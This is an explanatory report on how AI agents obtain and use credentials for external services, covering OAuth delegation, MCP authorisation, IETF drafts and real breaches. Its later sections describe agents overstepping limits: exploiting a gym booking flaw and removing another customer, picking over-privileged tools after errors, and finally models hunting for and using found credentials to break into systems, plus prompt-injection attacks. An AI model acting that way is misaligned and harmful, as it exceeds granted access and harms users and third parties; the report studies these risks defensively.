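# Access Control and Licensing Risks When AI Agents Hold Credentials for External Services

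## Credentials, permissions and how an AI agent comes to hold them

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools, with little or no human input between the steps. For example, an agent can open a railway's website, compare the fares and buy a ticket, whereas a chatbot only answers a question about train times. Definitions in the field differ more in wording than in substance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, emphasizes that an agent acts on choices the AI model makes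 while it runs, whereas traditional software follows rules a programmer wrote beforehand.

Much of what people want from agents happens on external services, meaning websites, databases, publisher platforms and APIs (interfaces through which one program sends requests to another) that someone other than the user or the agent's maker runs. Few of these services allow anyone to do anything important without a credential, which here means anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, an API key or a certificate. Security standards use the word more narrowly. In NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms, a credential is the record that ties an identity to an "authenticator", such as a password. The everyday sense is more useful for agents because what matters first is whether the thing the agent holds gives it access.

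Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. By NIST's definition, people authenticate by proving that they possess and control an authenticator that belongs to the account. This is weaker than it sounds, because a server that checks a password will treat an agent that enters it as the account holder. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) insist on keeping authentication and authorisation apart because they fail separately. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the user's authority for a particular action. For example, a bank may know for certain that a transfer request comes from a customer's agent, even if the customer never agreed to the transfer.

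### Why possession is enough

Most of the credentials that agents use are bearer credentials. The service accepts them from whoever holds them without checking who that is, just as a cloakroom attendant gives a coat to whoever presents the ticket.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, a common type of credential, defines them as tokens that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving that they also hold a secret cryptographic key. A service can instead tie a token to such a key and demand proof of it, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Ordinary API keys have no such protection. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity management, says that they "do not prove identity". Passwords and session cookies are also unprotected unless the service adds a further check.

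Agents are easy to set up because a copied credential gives the same access as the original. The user pastes a string of characters into a box and the agent can start work, with no change to the service. Leaks are serious for the same reason, since a copy in a log file gives that access too. Surapani and colleagues note that with a static API key, the service cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one.

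### How agents obtain access

In the simplest arrangement, users log in to a website themselves, perhaps confirming the login on a phone, and then let the agent read pages, click and fill in forms in the open browser. The browser keeps a session cookie, a small file that keeps it logged in, and sends it with each request, whether the user or the agent clicked. The service's logs therefore record the agent's actions as the user's. South points out that these agents bypass the controls that services have built into their APIs, because they use the pages made for people. University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, a June 2026 advisory to the university's community, warns that such agents share the user's login permissions, and tells people not to let them control active sessions in critical systems, including research systems. The user can withdraw access by stopping the agent or logging out, but needs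 to check that it has stopped, because some agents keep running in the background. The service can also end the session, but this logs out the user as well as the agent.

An agent that has the user's password or a copied session cookie can work from another machine while the user is asleep. Security staff have told people for decades not to share passwords, but NIST observes that giving them to agents "has quickly become a common pattern". When an agent acts with the user's own credential, it is usually called impersonation. The service records only the user's name, though perhaps with an unfamiliar network address. How the user revokes access depends on what they handed over. A cookie stops working when the session expires or the user logs out properly, and closing the window may not be enough. A password works until the user changes it, and some services leave existing sessions open even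 then.

An agent may also ask for a password partway through a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data sources, has a feature for requesting more input from the user. NIST notes that this feature could be used to collect credentials, but that the protocol warns against doing so.

An AI agent may come to hold an API key that nobody meant to give it. An API key is a long random string that a service issues for programs to use, and developers commonly store it in a settings file. An agent that runs on the same computer under the user's account can usually read whatever the user can read, including that file. NIST lists configuration files and logs among the places where keys are left unprotected, and warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more. A key identifies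 only the account it belongs to, so the service can't tell apart five programs that share one. Withdrawing a key means deleting it and issuing a new one, which breaks every other program that relied on it until somebody updates the settings, so people have good reason to put it off.

Many organisations run their AI agents on shared API keys. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% do so and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. These figures are second-hand and cover only organisations. Individuals probably do no better, since they have no IT department to set up separate credentials for their agents.

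OAuth is a standard designed to avoid this sharing by letting a user give an application access to an account through a limited token instead of the password. Most people have seen it as a screen where an app requests permission to read their calendar. The token has a scope, which lists the actions or data it permits, and a lifetime; the sample token in Jones and Hardt expires after an hour. The service can record which application is calling and for whose account, but it may not be able to determine whether a person or an AI model inside the application chose the request. Access is also much easier to withdraw, because the user or the service can cancel one token without changing the password or disrupting other applications. How quickly the cancellation takes effect depends on the service. Scopes are also coarse. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a permission to send email does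 not specify the recipient or the task.

Finally, an agent can have its own account. NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates them. The service can then recognize the account as an agent's, identify the operator, and suspend the agent without affecting the operator's own access.

This is plainly the best arrangement for record-keeping, but it is also the one a private user of an outside website can least count on, because the website has to offer it. A company can register agents on its own systems, but a shop or a journal platform has little control over which agents its customers bring. NIST describes the standards work on agent credentials for consumers as still in its early phases. Booth and colleagues' concept paper concentrates on agents inside enterprises and leaves external agents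 from untrusted sources for later. NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, is still soliciting comments even on that narrower project, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the page's term for AI).

### Technical reach, law and contract

When a credential works, the user learns only that the server allowed the request. Permission has three layers, and different people control each one.

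- **Technical reach** is what the credential opens in practice. The service's engineers set it.
- **Law** here means mainly computer-misuse law, which deals with access without authorisation, and copyright law, which deals with copying. Legislatures and courts set it, and it changes at the border.
- **Contract** covers the terms of service that a user accepts and the licences that an institution signs on behalf of its members.

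Suppose a doctoral student writing a literature review asks an agent to collect 400 papers. She gives it an API key from a large publisher and the session cookie from her library's proxy, a university server that relays her requests so that publishers see them as coming from the campus.

Anthropic's *Literature access*, a help page for the company's Claude models, lists these same credentials, including an Elsevier API key with an institutional token and the address of a library proxy with a session cookie. The software looks for a free copy first, then tries the publisher routes for which it has keys, then the proxy. It sends each provider at most one request a second and identifies itself every time, so a publisher that inspects the requests closely can tell that they come from Claude. At one request a second, 400 requests to a single publisher take just under seven minutes. Anthropic adds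 that "No key bypasses a paywall". This describes technical access, since the credentials open what the student's university already pays for.

Suppose copyright law in the student's country lets researchers copy articles for computer analysis if they can lawfully read them. Suppose also that her library's licence with the publisher forbids automated downloading from the reading platform but allows it through the API. If the agent fetches a paper through the proxy, it breaks the licence, even though the server delivers the paper and copyright law permits the copy. If it fetches the same paper with the API key, the server, copyright law and the licence all allow it. The student may never learn which route the agent took.

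The layers can also conflict in other ways. If she graduates in June and nobody cancels the key, it may still open articles in September, when the licence no longer covers her. A publisher's automatic defences may cut her off in the middle of a download that both the law and the licence allow. Real statutes and licences vary a good deal, so a review that draws on a dozen publishers can be subject to a dozen different sets of rules.

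### What changes when the holder is an agent

For decades, scripts have called external services with stored keys, and professors have lent passwords to research assistants. An AI agent resembles both, so people give it credentials in the same ways.

An agent works as fast as a script. A human assistant who needed two minutes for each paper would spend more than thirteen hours on the 400 papers, and would have time to read a warning email from the library on the first evening. An agent may finish the job before anyone notices it has started. It can also make mistakes too quickly for the user to stop them, and the University of Kansas advisory warns that an agent can delete files or send wrong messages before the user can step in.

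Unlike a script, an AI agent chooses its own steps. In Surapani and colleagues' comparison, a conventional automated account runs a stable program against resources that somebody defined in advance. A cautious librarian could read that program before it ran. An agent told to "collect these 400 papers" decides how to do it as it goes. If the key fails on one paper, the agent might try the proxy, the author's homepage, or another key that it finds on the disk.

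A small Australian case shows how far an agent's choice of steps can stray from what its user asked for. In *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user*, Sharma (2026) cites a report by the broadcaster ABC about a man who asked OpenClaw, an agent program running Anthropic's Claude model, to book him a place in a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the system was meant to allow. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the man had not asked it to do. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, added in a notice the next day that the agent could not reverse the removal. The public account rests on one news report, so it does not show how often such things happen. But the request was harmless, and it is hard to see how the user could have listed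 in advance everything the agent should leave alone. Booth and colleagues raise the same difficulty as an open question. Least privilege, the rule that an actor gets only the access its present task needs, is difficult to apply when nobody can fully predict what the task will need.

An AI agent takes in the user's request and the text of a paper together, and may treat a sentence in the paper as another instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. A script would handle the same paper only as data to save, and a human assistant who found a line telling them to email the library cookie to an unknown address would dismiss or report it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, lists outside data such as web search results among the routes for prompt injection. The student's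 agent has access to her library session while it reads 400 documents by people she has never met, and any of them could contain such an instruction.

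## How a person's authority is passed to an agent

The student's agent is dangerous in that example because it holds her session cookie, which gives it access to everything her library account can access. Delegation avoids this by giving the agent only part of her authority, in a form that records both her and the agent.

On the web, people mostly delegate their authority through OAuth. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, maintains OAuth. The IETF's charter for the group, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), gives the example of a user of a photo-sharing site who lets another website print her private pictures.

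### From login to token

Suppose the student's publisher offers OAuth for its article API. The usual procedure, the authorisation-code flow, then goes like this:

1. The agent opens the publisher's login page in her browser. The web address includes the agent's identifier and the scope it wants, such as permission to read articles.
2. She logs in on the publisher's page, which asks whether she approves the request. The agent never sees her password.
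3. If she approves, the publisher's authorisation server (the machine that issues tokens) sends her browser back to the agent with a short single-use code.
4. The agent sends the code directly to the authorisation server, with proof of its own identity, and receives an access token.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request for an article, and the API checks it before answering.

The flow puts a code in the web address instead of a token because web addresses end up in browser histories and logs, and anyone who found a token there could use it. The code is of little use alone. In current versions of the flow, the agent must also send a secret value it generated at the start, which an eavesdropper doesn't have.

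The student proves who she is in step 2, and the agent proves who it is in step 4. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for applying existing standards to agents, keeps these two proofs separate. It recommends that the agent prove its identity with a short-lived cryptographic credential instead of a fixed secret stored for years.

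The server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent can use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. This lets a job run overnight, but anyone who steals the refresh token can also keep getting access tokens.

### Token exchange

Suppose some of the papers are available only through the publisher's separate text-mining service, which rejects the token for the article API. The agent could send the student back to the login page, or it could use token exchange, an IETF standard (RFC 8693), to ask the authorisation server for a suitable token. The agent sends a subject token representing the person and can add an actor token representing whoever is doing the work. The server checks them against its rules and issues a new token, often with fewer permissions than the old one.

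The new token might contain the following:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The publisher's authorisation server | Who vouches for the token |
| Subject | Student 4821 | Whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | Literature agent | Who is making the request |
| Audience | Text-mining service | The only service that should accept the token |
| Scope | Read articles | What the token permits |
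| Expiry | 14:15 | When it stops working, 15 minutes after issue |

In plain words, the literature agent may read articles on the text-mining service for student 4821 until 14:15. The issuer signs the contents, so the service can detect any change to them.

If the actor line is missing, the agent is impersonating the student, and the publisher sees only student 4821. RFC 8693 also allows this, so using token exchange doesn't guarantee that anybody records the agent.

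A service account has the opposite defect, because the agent logs in as itself and the student's name doesn't appear in the log. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a standard OAuth procedure for agents that act on their own behalf, such as a nightly job that tidies a university's own repository. On a publisher's platform, though, the publisher couldn't tell from a service account which member of the university was reading, or whether that person had graduated.

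Delegation has a drawback for users because a service can more easily refuse an agent that identifies itself. People whose agents work well with their session cookies have little reason to switch to delegation.

### How the types of credential compare

The token in the table could still be a bearer token. The issuer can guard against theft by adding to the token a fingerprint of a cryptographic key that only the agent holds. The agent then signs each request with that key.

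A verifiable credential, by contrast, is a signed statement about its holder, such as a university's confirmation that she is a current student. The OAuth group is finishing a format that lets the holder reveal some facts and hide others, along with a status list that an issuer can use to withdraw credentials. The publisher would still have to decide what a current student's agent may do.

| Credential | How narrow it can be | How it ends | What the service can log |
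|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Often a whole account; some services offer narrower keys | Somebody deletes it, which cuts off every program that shares it | The account |
| Delegated bearer token | Chosen actions on one service, for minutes or hours | It expires, or the issuer cancels it | The person, the application and, if the token has an actor field, the agent |
| Key-bound token | The same, and usable only with the right key | The same | The same, with evidence that the requester held the key |
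| Verifiable credential | Chosen facts about the holder; the service sets the permitted actions | It expires, or the issuer marks it as withdrawn | The issuer and the facts disclosed, perhaps without a name |

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, and the first row of the table shows why. A key-bound token that names both person and agent would suit the student best of the four, but it protects only against theft. If malicious text in a paper leads her agent to make a bad request, the agent will sign that request with its own key.

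A cancelled token can also keep working for longer than the table suggests. Some services check with the issuer each time they receive a token, so they reject a cancelled one at once. Others check only the signature and expiry time, so they usually accept a cancelled token until it expires.

### Where agents break OAuth's assumptions

The photo-printing example involves a person at a browser, one application and a single call from one website to another. An agent that works through 400 papers overnight with several helpers may involve none of these. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) lists seven gaps that result. The paper is the first version of one engineer's draft, and the list partly serves to promote the protocol Sweeney proposes to fill all seven. Others in the field have independently raised several of the same problems.

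The most obvious problem is that the user may be absent when an agent needs approval, with no browser window in which to ask for it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend an existing standard called CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), which can send the request to the user's phone. They acknowledge that it fits badly when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task. They also say that clicking "approve" in the agent's own window isn't enough, because the authorisation server has to grant the permission. If the user is asleep, the agent has to wait or rely on authority the user gave earlier, usually through a refresh token. Sweeney would not give agents refresh tokens at all, but a rival draft that Sweeney describes would give them delegated refresh tokens of their own.

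OAuth also expects an application to register before it requests access, but agents can be started by the dozen and run for only minutes. Sweeney wants each agent to generate a key when it starts and use that as its identity, with no registration. This takes little effort, but a service can't tell from a new key who runs the agent, and Sweeney acknowledges that an agent's statement of which AI model it uses is unverified. The registration problem is also somewhat smaller than the draft implies, because software can now identify itself with a web address where its maker publishes its details, without registering at each service. However, that address identifies the product and not the particular copy that is running.

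A third difficulty is that scopes are coarse. Another IETF standard, RFC 9396, defines a format for detailed permissions, but Sweeney notes that it has no vocabulary for agents. In Sweeney's sample, an agent may list and fetch files from one Google Drive folder, with at most ten calls and 10 MB per response. Somebody has to work out such limits for every task. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to translate a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions before it asks for access, but their framework doesn't cover how. That translation looks like the hardest part, because a token can match the agent's request exactly and still grant the wrong permissions for the task.

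The risks grow when an agent passes work to sub-agents. Token exchange can record a nested chain of actors, but under RFC 8693 the earlier actors are informational only, and according to Sweeney, no existing standard requires each new token to be narrower than the last. Sweeney also describes a weakness called chain splicing, reported to the OAuth group's mailing list in February 2026. A compromised agent in the middle of a chain presents a subject token from one delegation with an actor token from another, and the authorisation server can then sign a token recording a delegation that never happened. Under Sweeney's protocol, a central server would check that each sub-agent gets strictly less authority than its parent, and sign a receipt for every step.

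Many sub-agents don't have their own token. According to IETF notes from a July 2026 meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the main agent's credentials, so every request seems to come from the main agent.

Revocation has to follow the same chain. Suppose the student's agent has started five sub-agents when she changes her mind. Cancelling the agent's token doesn't necessarily cancel the five tokens derived from it, because RFC 8693 leaves revocation to whoever builds the system. Sweeney would require the central server to cancel the first token within one second and all its descendants within five, and advises limiting the chain to five levels. This is feasible in Sweeney's design because the agents' requests go through that server. It would be much harder if the sub-agents presented signed tokens directly to a dozen publishers.

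Kasselman and colleagues rely more on short lifetimes, which they describe as an alternative to explicit revocation. Short lifetimes give little protection when the agent is fast. The student's agent would finish its 400 papers in less than half the 15-minute lifetime that Sweeney recommends.

Sweeney identifies two remaining gaps. The first is that many services accept only a plain API key or an ordinary token, and there is no standard for letting an agent use that key or token without seeing it. The proposed remedy is a credential broker. The second is the lack of a standard record of which agent used whose credential, for what, and under which chain of delegation. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a May 2026 draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), describes a similar problem with existing audit methods, which often capture isolated events without the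 delegation behind them.

### What MCP requires

Many agents use OAuth through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. The protocol's current version is dated 28 July 2026.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets out optional authorisation rules in *Authorization* (2026). They cover MCP servers (the programs that offer tools or data to an agent) that the agent reaches over the web. A server that runs on the user's own computer should instead take credentials from its environment, which in practice often means an API key in a settings file. A user who sees that a tool "supports MCP" therefore can't conclude that it uses delegated tokens.

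When a web server supports authorisation, the protocol requires the agent's software to name that server when requesting a token. The server must reject tokens issued for any other recipient, and it must not pass the agent's token on to another service. An MCP server that fetches articles from a publisher therefore needs a separate credential for the publisher, and that credential determines whether the publisher learns who the reader is.

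The software should start with few permissions. If the server refuses a request because the token's scopes are too narrow, the software can ask the authorisation server for more, which is called step-up authorisation. It should include its earlier scopes in the new request so that it doesn't lose them. As a result, permissions tend to accumulate during a long task, and a user who approves one small addition after another may grant far more than she would have accepted at the start.

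The July version made six changes to authorisation. One, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), addresses mix-up attacks, in which an attacker confuses the software about which authorisation server it is dealing with. These attacks are more of a problem for MCP because a single application often connects to many servers. The software must now compare any issuer named in the response with the one it expected. Another change, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), stops software from reusing its registration credentials with a different authorisation server. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that all six changes apply practices known in OAuth deployments for years.

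Parecki (2026), who works on OAuth at the IETF, writes that static API keys and repeated OAuth approvals "completely break down at scale". An MCP extension for employers is meant to fix this. Administrators decide in advance which staff may connect to which MCP servers, and each employee logs in once. Carleton (2026) announced in June, in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, that the extension was stable.

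The employer thus gives the consent that the employee used to give. According to InfoQ (2026), the extension controls who may connect and with what scope, but doesn't check what the agent does afterwards. The servers that had adopted it by the announcement include the workplace tools Asana, Atlassian, Canva and Figma, and the extension doesn't help people who use their own agents to shop.

### The drafts late in 2026

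Every draft mentioned here is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless somebody revises them, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as "work in progress".

The IETF approved a new charter for the OAuth group on 4 June 2026, the first since 2016. It adds "authorization of automated agents working on behalf of users" to the group's work, including agents that act across several organisations, but gives no date for an agent delegation standard. The dated milestones are for OAuth 2.1 (a consolidated version of the core standard), a format for verifiable credentials, and transaction tokens, which carry a narrow permission between the parts of one organisation's systems.

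At a meeting three days earlier, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents from the previous six months, which Anthropic's Claude had helped to find and evaluate (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation, and several authors were competing for the same acronym. Fletcher asked how many of the drafts were in use and how many were AI-generated. The chair wanted to see people willing to implement a draft before the group spent time on it.

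The framework by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced furthest. It went to WIMSE, the IETF group that works on identities for software. According to the July notes, several people favoured adopting it, at least two of whom appear to be its co-authors. One participant objected that it blurred definitions, and another doubted that every agent fits its central category of a "workload", roughly a running piece of software with its own identity. The group adopted it, and by 9 September it had been succeeded by an official working-group draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

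The other drafts belong to their authors and have no such standing. Sweeney's expires on 29 January 2027. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions, including one that keeps evidence of the user's consent, and expires on 7 January. Kumar (2026) proposes a smaller package of human consent, key-bound tokens and delegation that narrows at each step, in a draft that expires on 3 March. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a June draft, sets out a new protocol and expires on 17 December 2026.

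Some drafts have already lapsed. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed that the authorisation request identify the specific agent that would act for the user. It expired in February 2026 without a working group adopting it. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 draft, proposed a verifiable record of each step in a delegation chain. Its printed expiry date was 18 September.

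The active drafts disagree on how agents should delegate authority and handle credentials. Sweeney wants the central server to approve every sub-delegation. A competing draft, as Sweeney describes it, lets an agent make a narrower token offline, which a service can verify with the original issuer's key. The offline method avoids relying on a central server that could fail or slow everything down. Sweeney accepts that drawback in order to be able to cancel a whole chain of delegations within seconds. Kasselman and colleagues let the agent's software hold its credentials but forbid the language model inside it from seeing them, whereas Sweeney keeps the user's credentials away from the agent altogether.

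### Adapt OAuth or replace it?

Lombardo, who co-wrote the WIMSE framework, argues in *Assembly Required* that the field has an "assembly gap", not a standards gap. An agent needs an identifier, credentials and permissions, just as any other software does. Engineers already have standards for all of these, and mostly need a guide to combining them (a "profile", in standards jargon). As evidence, Lombardo cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, which now let customers' software connect to their platforms without static API keys. This is good evidence about companies that connect their own software to a supplier, but weaker evidence about a private person's agent on a website with no prior arrangement to accept it.

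Lombardo also accepts that some pieces are missing, including approval in the middle of a task. Several of the framework's co-authors have drafted an extension for this. The service would issue a signed request for approval of one operation, the agent would relay it, and the user's approval would produce a token for that operation alone.

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, disagrees. At the June meeting, Hardt said that OAuth "doesn't have the right foundation for what we need", but also saw value in extending it for deployments that need only a little more. In AAuth, Hardt's alternative, the agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, and the protocol covers arrangements from a simple identity check to one that involves four parties. Hardt reported three deployments, with four more on the way. The existing deployments show that the protocol runs, but they are little evidence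 of whether publishers, banks and shops would adopt it.

The two sides are closer than the number of drafts suggests. Sweeney lists seven gaps but defines no new token format and only combines existing standards. Parecki co-wrote the WIMSE framework and both drafts by Liu and colleagues. At the June meeting, Pieter Kasselman distinguished short-term fixes to existing OAuth systems from infrastructure replacements that could take nearly a decade.

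For the next few years, the case for adapting OAuth seems stronger than the case for a new protocol. The code flow and token exchange can already handle one student, one agent and one publisher, if the publisher offers them. The case for a new protocol is strongest when agents delegate work to other agents across several organisations while the user is away. Even people who favour existing standards are writing extensions for that situation.

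## How agents leak, misuse or exceed their credentials

Even if the publisher gives the student's agent a narrow, short-lived token, someone may steal it, malicious instructions in a paper may misdirect the agent, or the agent may use a more powerful key when a download fails.

### Leaks and theft

When an agent opens a settings file to find an API key, the key becomes part of the text the model is working on. It can then end up in a saved transcript, an error log, a message to a sub-agent or a script the agent writes. If the student publishes that script alongside her review, anyone who reads it can use her key. Developers leaked keys in shared code long before agents existed, but a person who opens a settings file doesn't usually copy its contents into a record of their work.

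The program around the model can also leak a key. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users whether they trust a repository (a project's folder of code) before it starts work there. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious repository extract data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user answered, so being careful at the prompt gave no protection. The flaw is evidence that keys could leak, but not of how many did. Version 2.0.65 fixed it.

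Losses can be much larger when one firm holds credentials for many customers. In August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens belonging to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent run by the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves exported large volumes of Salesforce data and then searched them for more credentials, such as passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud service. They also queried customer support cases, where people sometimes paste passwords. A token for one chat agent could therefore lead to systems unconnected to that agent. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected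 organisations.

According to Salesloft's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to the GitHub account where the company kept code between March and June 2025. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or Drift's environment, or why the company kept the tokens there.

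On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Because Drift's customers had used delegated tokens, as good practice recommends, Salesloft could cancel the tokens without asking anyone to change a password, and the email theft could reach only accounts connected to Drift. But the tokens worked as well for the thieves as for Drift. Tying each token to a cryptographic key would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the keys somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone tricked the chat agent itself, and a more capable model behind it would have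 made no difference.

In the spring of 2026, a similar theft affected Vercel, a company that hosts websites. *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (Salmon, 2026) reports that an attacker first compromised Context.ai, a small AI supplier whose tool a Vercel employee had used with a work Google account. A timeline from the security company Trend Micro lists as confirmed that the attacker used a stolen OAuth token to enter the employee's account, moved into Vercel's internal systems, and began listing customers' environment variables, which are settings where developers often keep API keys. Customers could therefore be exposed without having used Context.ai themselves. The alleged sale of the data remains unverified. One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had warned them on 10 April about a leaked key, nine days before Vercel published its bulletin.

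Excess permissions make any such theft worse, because a thief who takes an agent's credential also gets its unused permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2022 count by Koishybayev and colleagues in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. It also cites a Microsoft analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Neither figure is about AI agents, but people give agents access through the same systems.

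### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An attacker who can't steal a credential may be able to make the agent use it for them. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a version of this problem, in which the agent uses the user's authority to act on text from an outside source. For example, an agent needs the user's permission to open an email inbox, but strangers write most of the messages in it.

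Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send information out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent without private data has little for an attacker to steal, and an attacker can't instruct an agent that reads only trusted text. If the agent can't send anything out, the attacker can still spoil its work but can't collect the data.

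Parkinson and colleagues point out that the danger comes from combining actions, not from any single one. Reading a private file, opening a public web page and posting a comment are all ordinary things for an agent to do, so a system that checks each request separately may allow all three. Revoking the agent's access to private files just before it opens a web page doesn't solve this, because whatever the agent has already read stays in its working text.

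A 2025 report by the security firm Invariant Labs describes how a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. An older type of GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the attack, but the user might next ask the agent to fix some code, which needs more access.

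The student's agent reads strangers' papers while holding her library session, and it can also send data out. It doesn't need an email account to do this, because a web request can carry text to whoever runs the website. An attacker might want her unpublished notes or the session cookie.

How often attackers succeed depends heavily on the software around the model. Rashidi reviews tests of the Open Agent Passport, a system that checks each action against a policy before the agent can carry it out. Attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time at first and 0% under a strict policy. That result assumes they couldn't tamper with the checking system, and neither percentage can be generalized to all agents.

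The leading agents also have software flaws that hostile content can exploit. In 2026 the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin added a category for coding agents. Contestants had to attack through content an agent would encounter in ordinary use, such as a web page or a repository, and attacks that only changed what the model wrote did not count. Rashidi reports that contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, although several attempts on the first two relied on flaws the companies already knew about. The vulnerabilities were in the program that runs the model, so a model that recognised every malicious sentence would not by itself have closed them.

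### Choosing more power than the task needs

Agents also use more access than a task requires when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), the main measurement of this, tested eleven models on 544 simulated office and computing tasks.

Each task came with six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with much greater ones. Any of the six could complete the task alone. Two AI models checked this, and human reviewers then discarded the doubtful cases. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. The ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and audit log. One of the powerful tools skips the checks and writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every directory in the company.

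The first time an agent used an ordinary tool, it got a temporary error, such as a message that the service was down for maintenance. The agent had five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. Two small models had the highest rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, with about 14 cases in 544, based on Yang and colleagues' breakdown.

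The models chose powerful tools much more often after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only five tasks, but did so in 13 more after one ordinary tool had failed and in another 35 after two had failed. This is a concern for long downloads, because publishers' servers are often briefly unavailable. Most models were also more likely to use administrator powers or skip a safety check than to act on more people or systems than necessary. Llama-3.1-8B skipped checks in 74.1% of the tasks that offered a way to do so, but widened the scope of its action in only 28.3% of the tasks that tested for that.

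The agents had permission to use all six tools, so an access-control system that enforced those permissions perfectly would have allowed all of these choices.

The study is limited because its tools were simulated and real tasks seldom come with six interchangeable ones. The headline rate also probably understates the problem. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026) ran the same 544 tasks on eight models in October. They point out that every ordinary tool works on the second attempt, so an agent that tries each one once and then turns to a powerful tool has used power it didn't need, but the headline rate doesn't count it. They also found that labelling each tool with its privilege level cut over-privileged choices by up to half, though on most models the labels alone mainly delayed the escalation.

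Agents also do things that are harmless in themselves but nobody requested, as in the Australian gym case. Rashidi cites measured rates of up to 17.1% for this behavior under realistic instructions, and found that none of the access-control papers in the review dealt with it.

### Using credentials that nobody gave them

The agents in these tests chose from a fixed list of tools, but an agent on a real computer can find access beyond the tools it was given. Anthropic had already seen one model, Claude Mythos Preview, use low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. In 2026 it found that several of its models had broken into real organisations' systems, in some cases with passwords and tokens they had found along the way.

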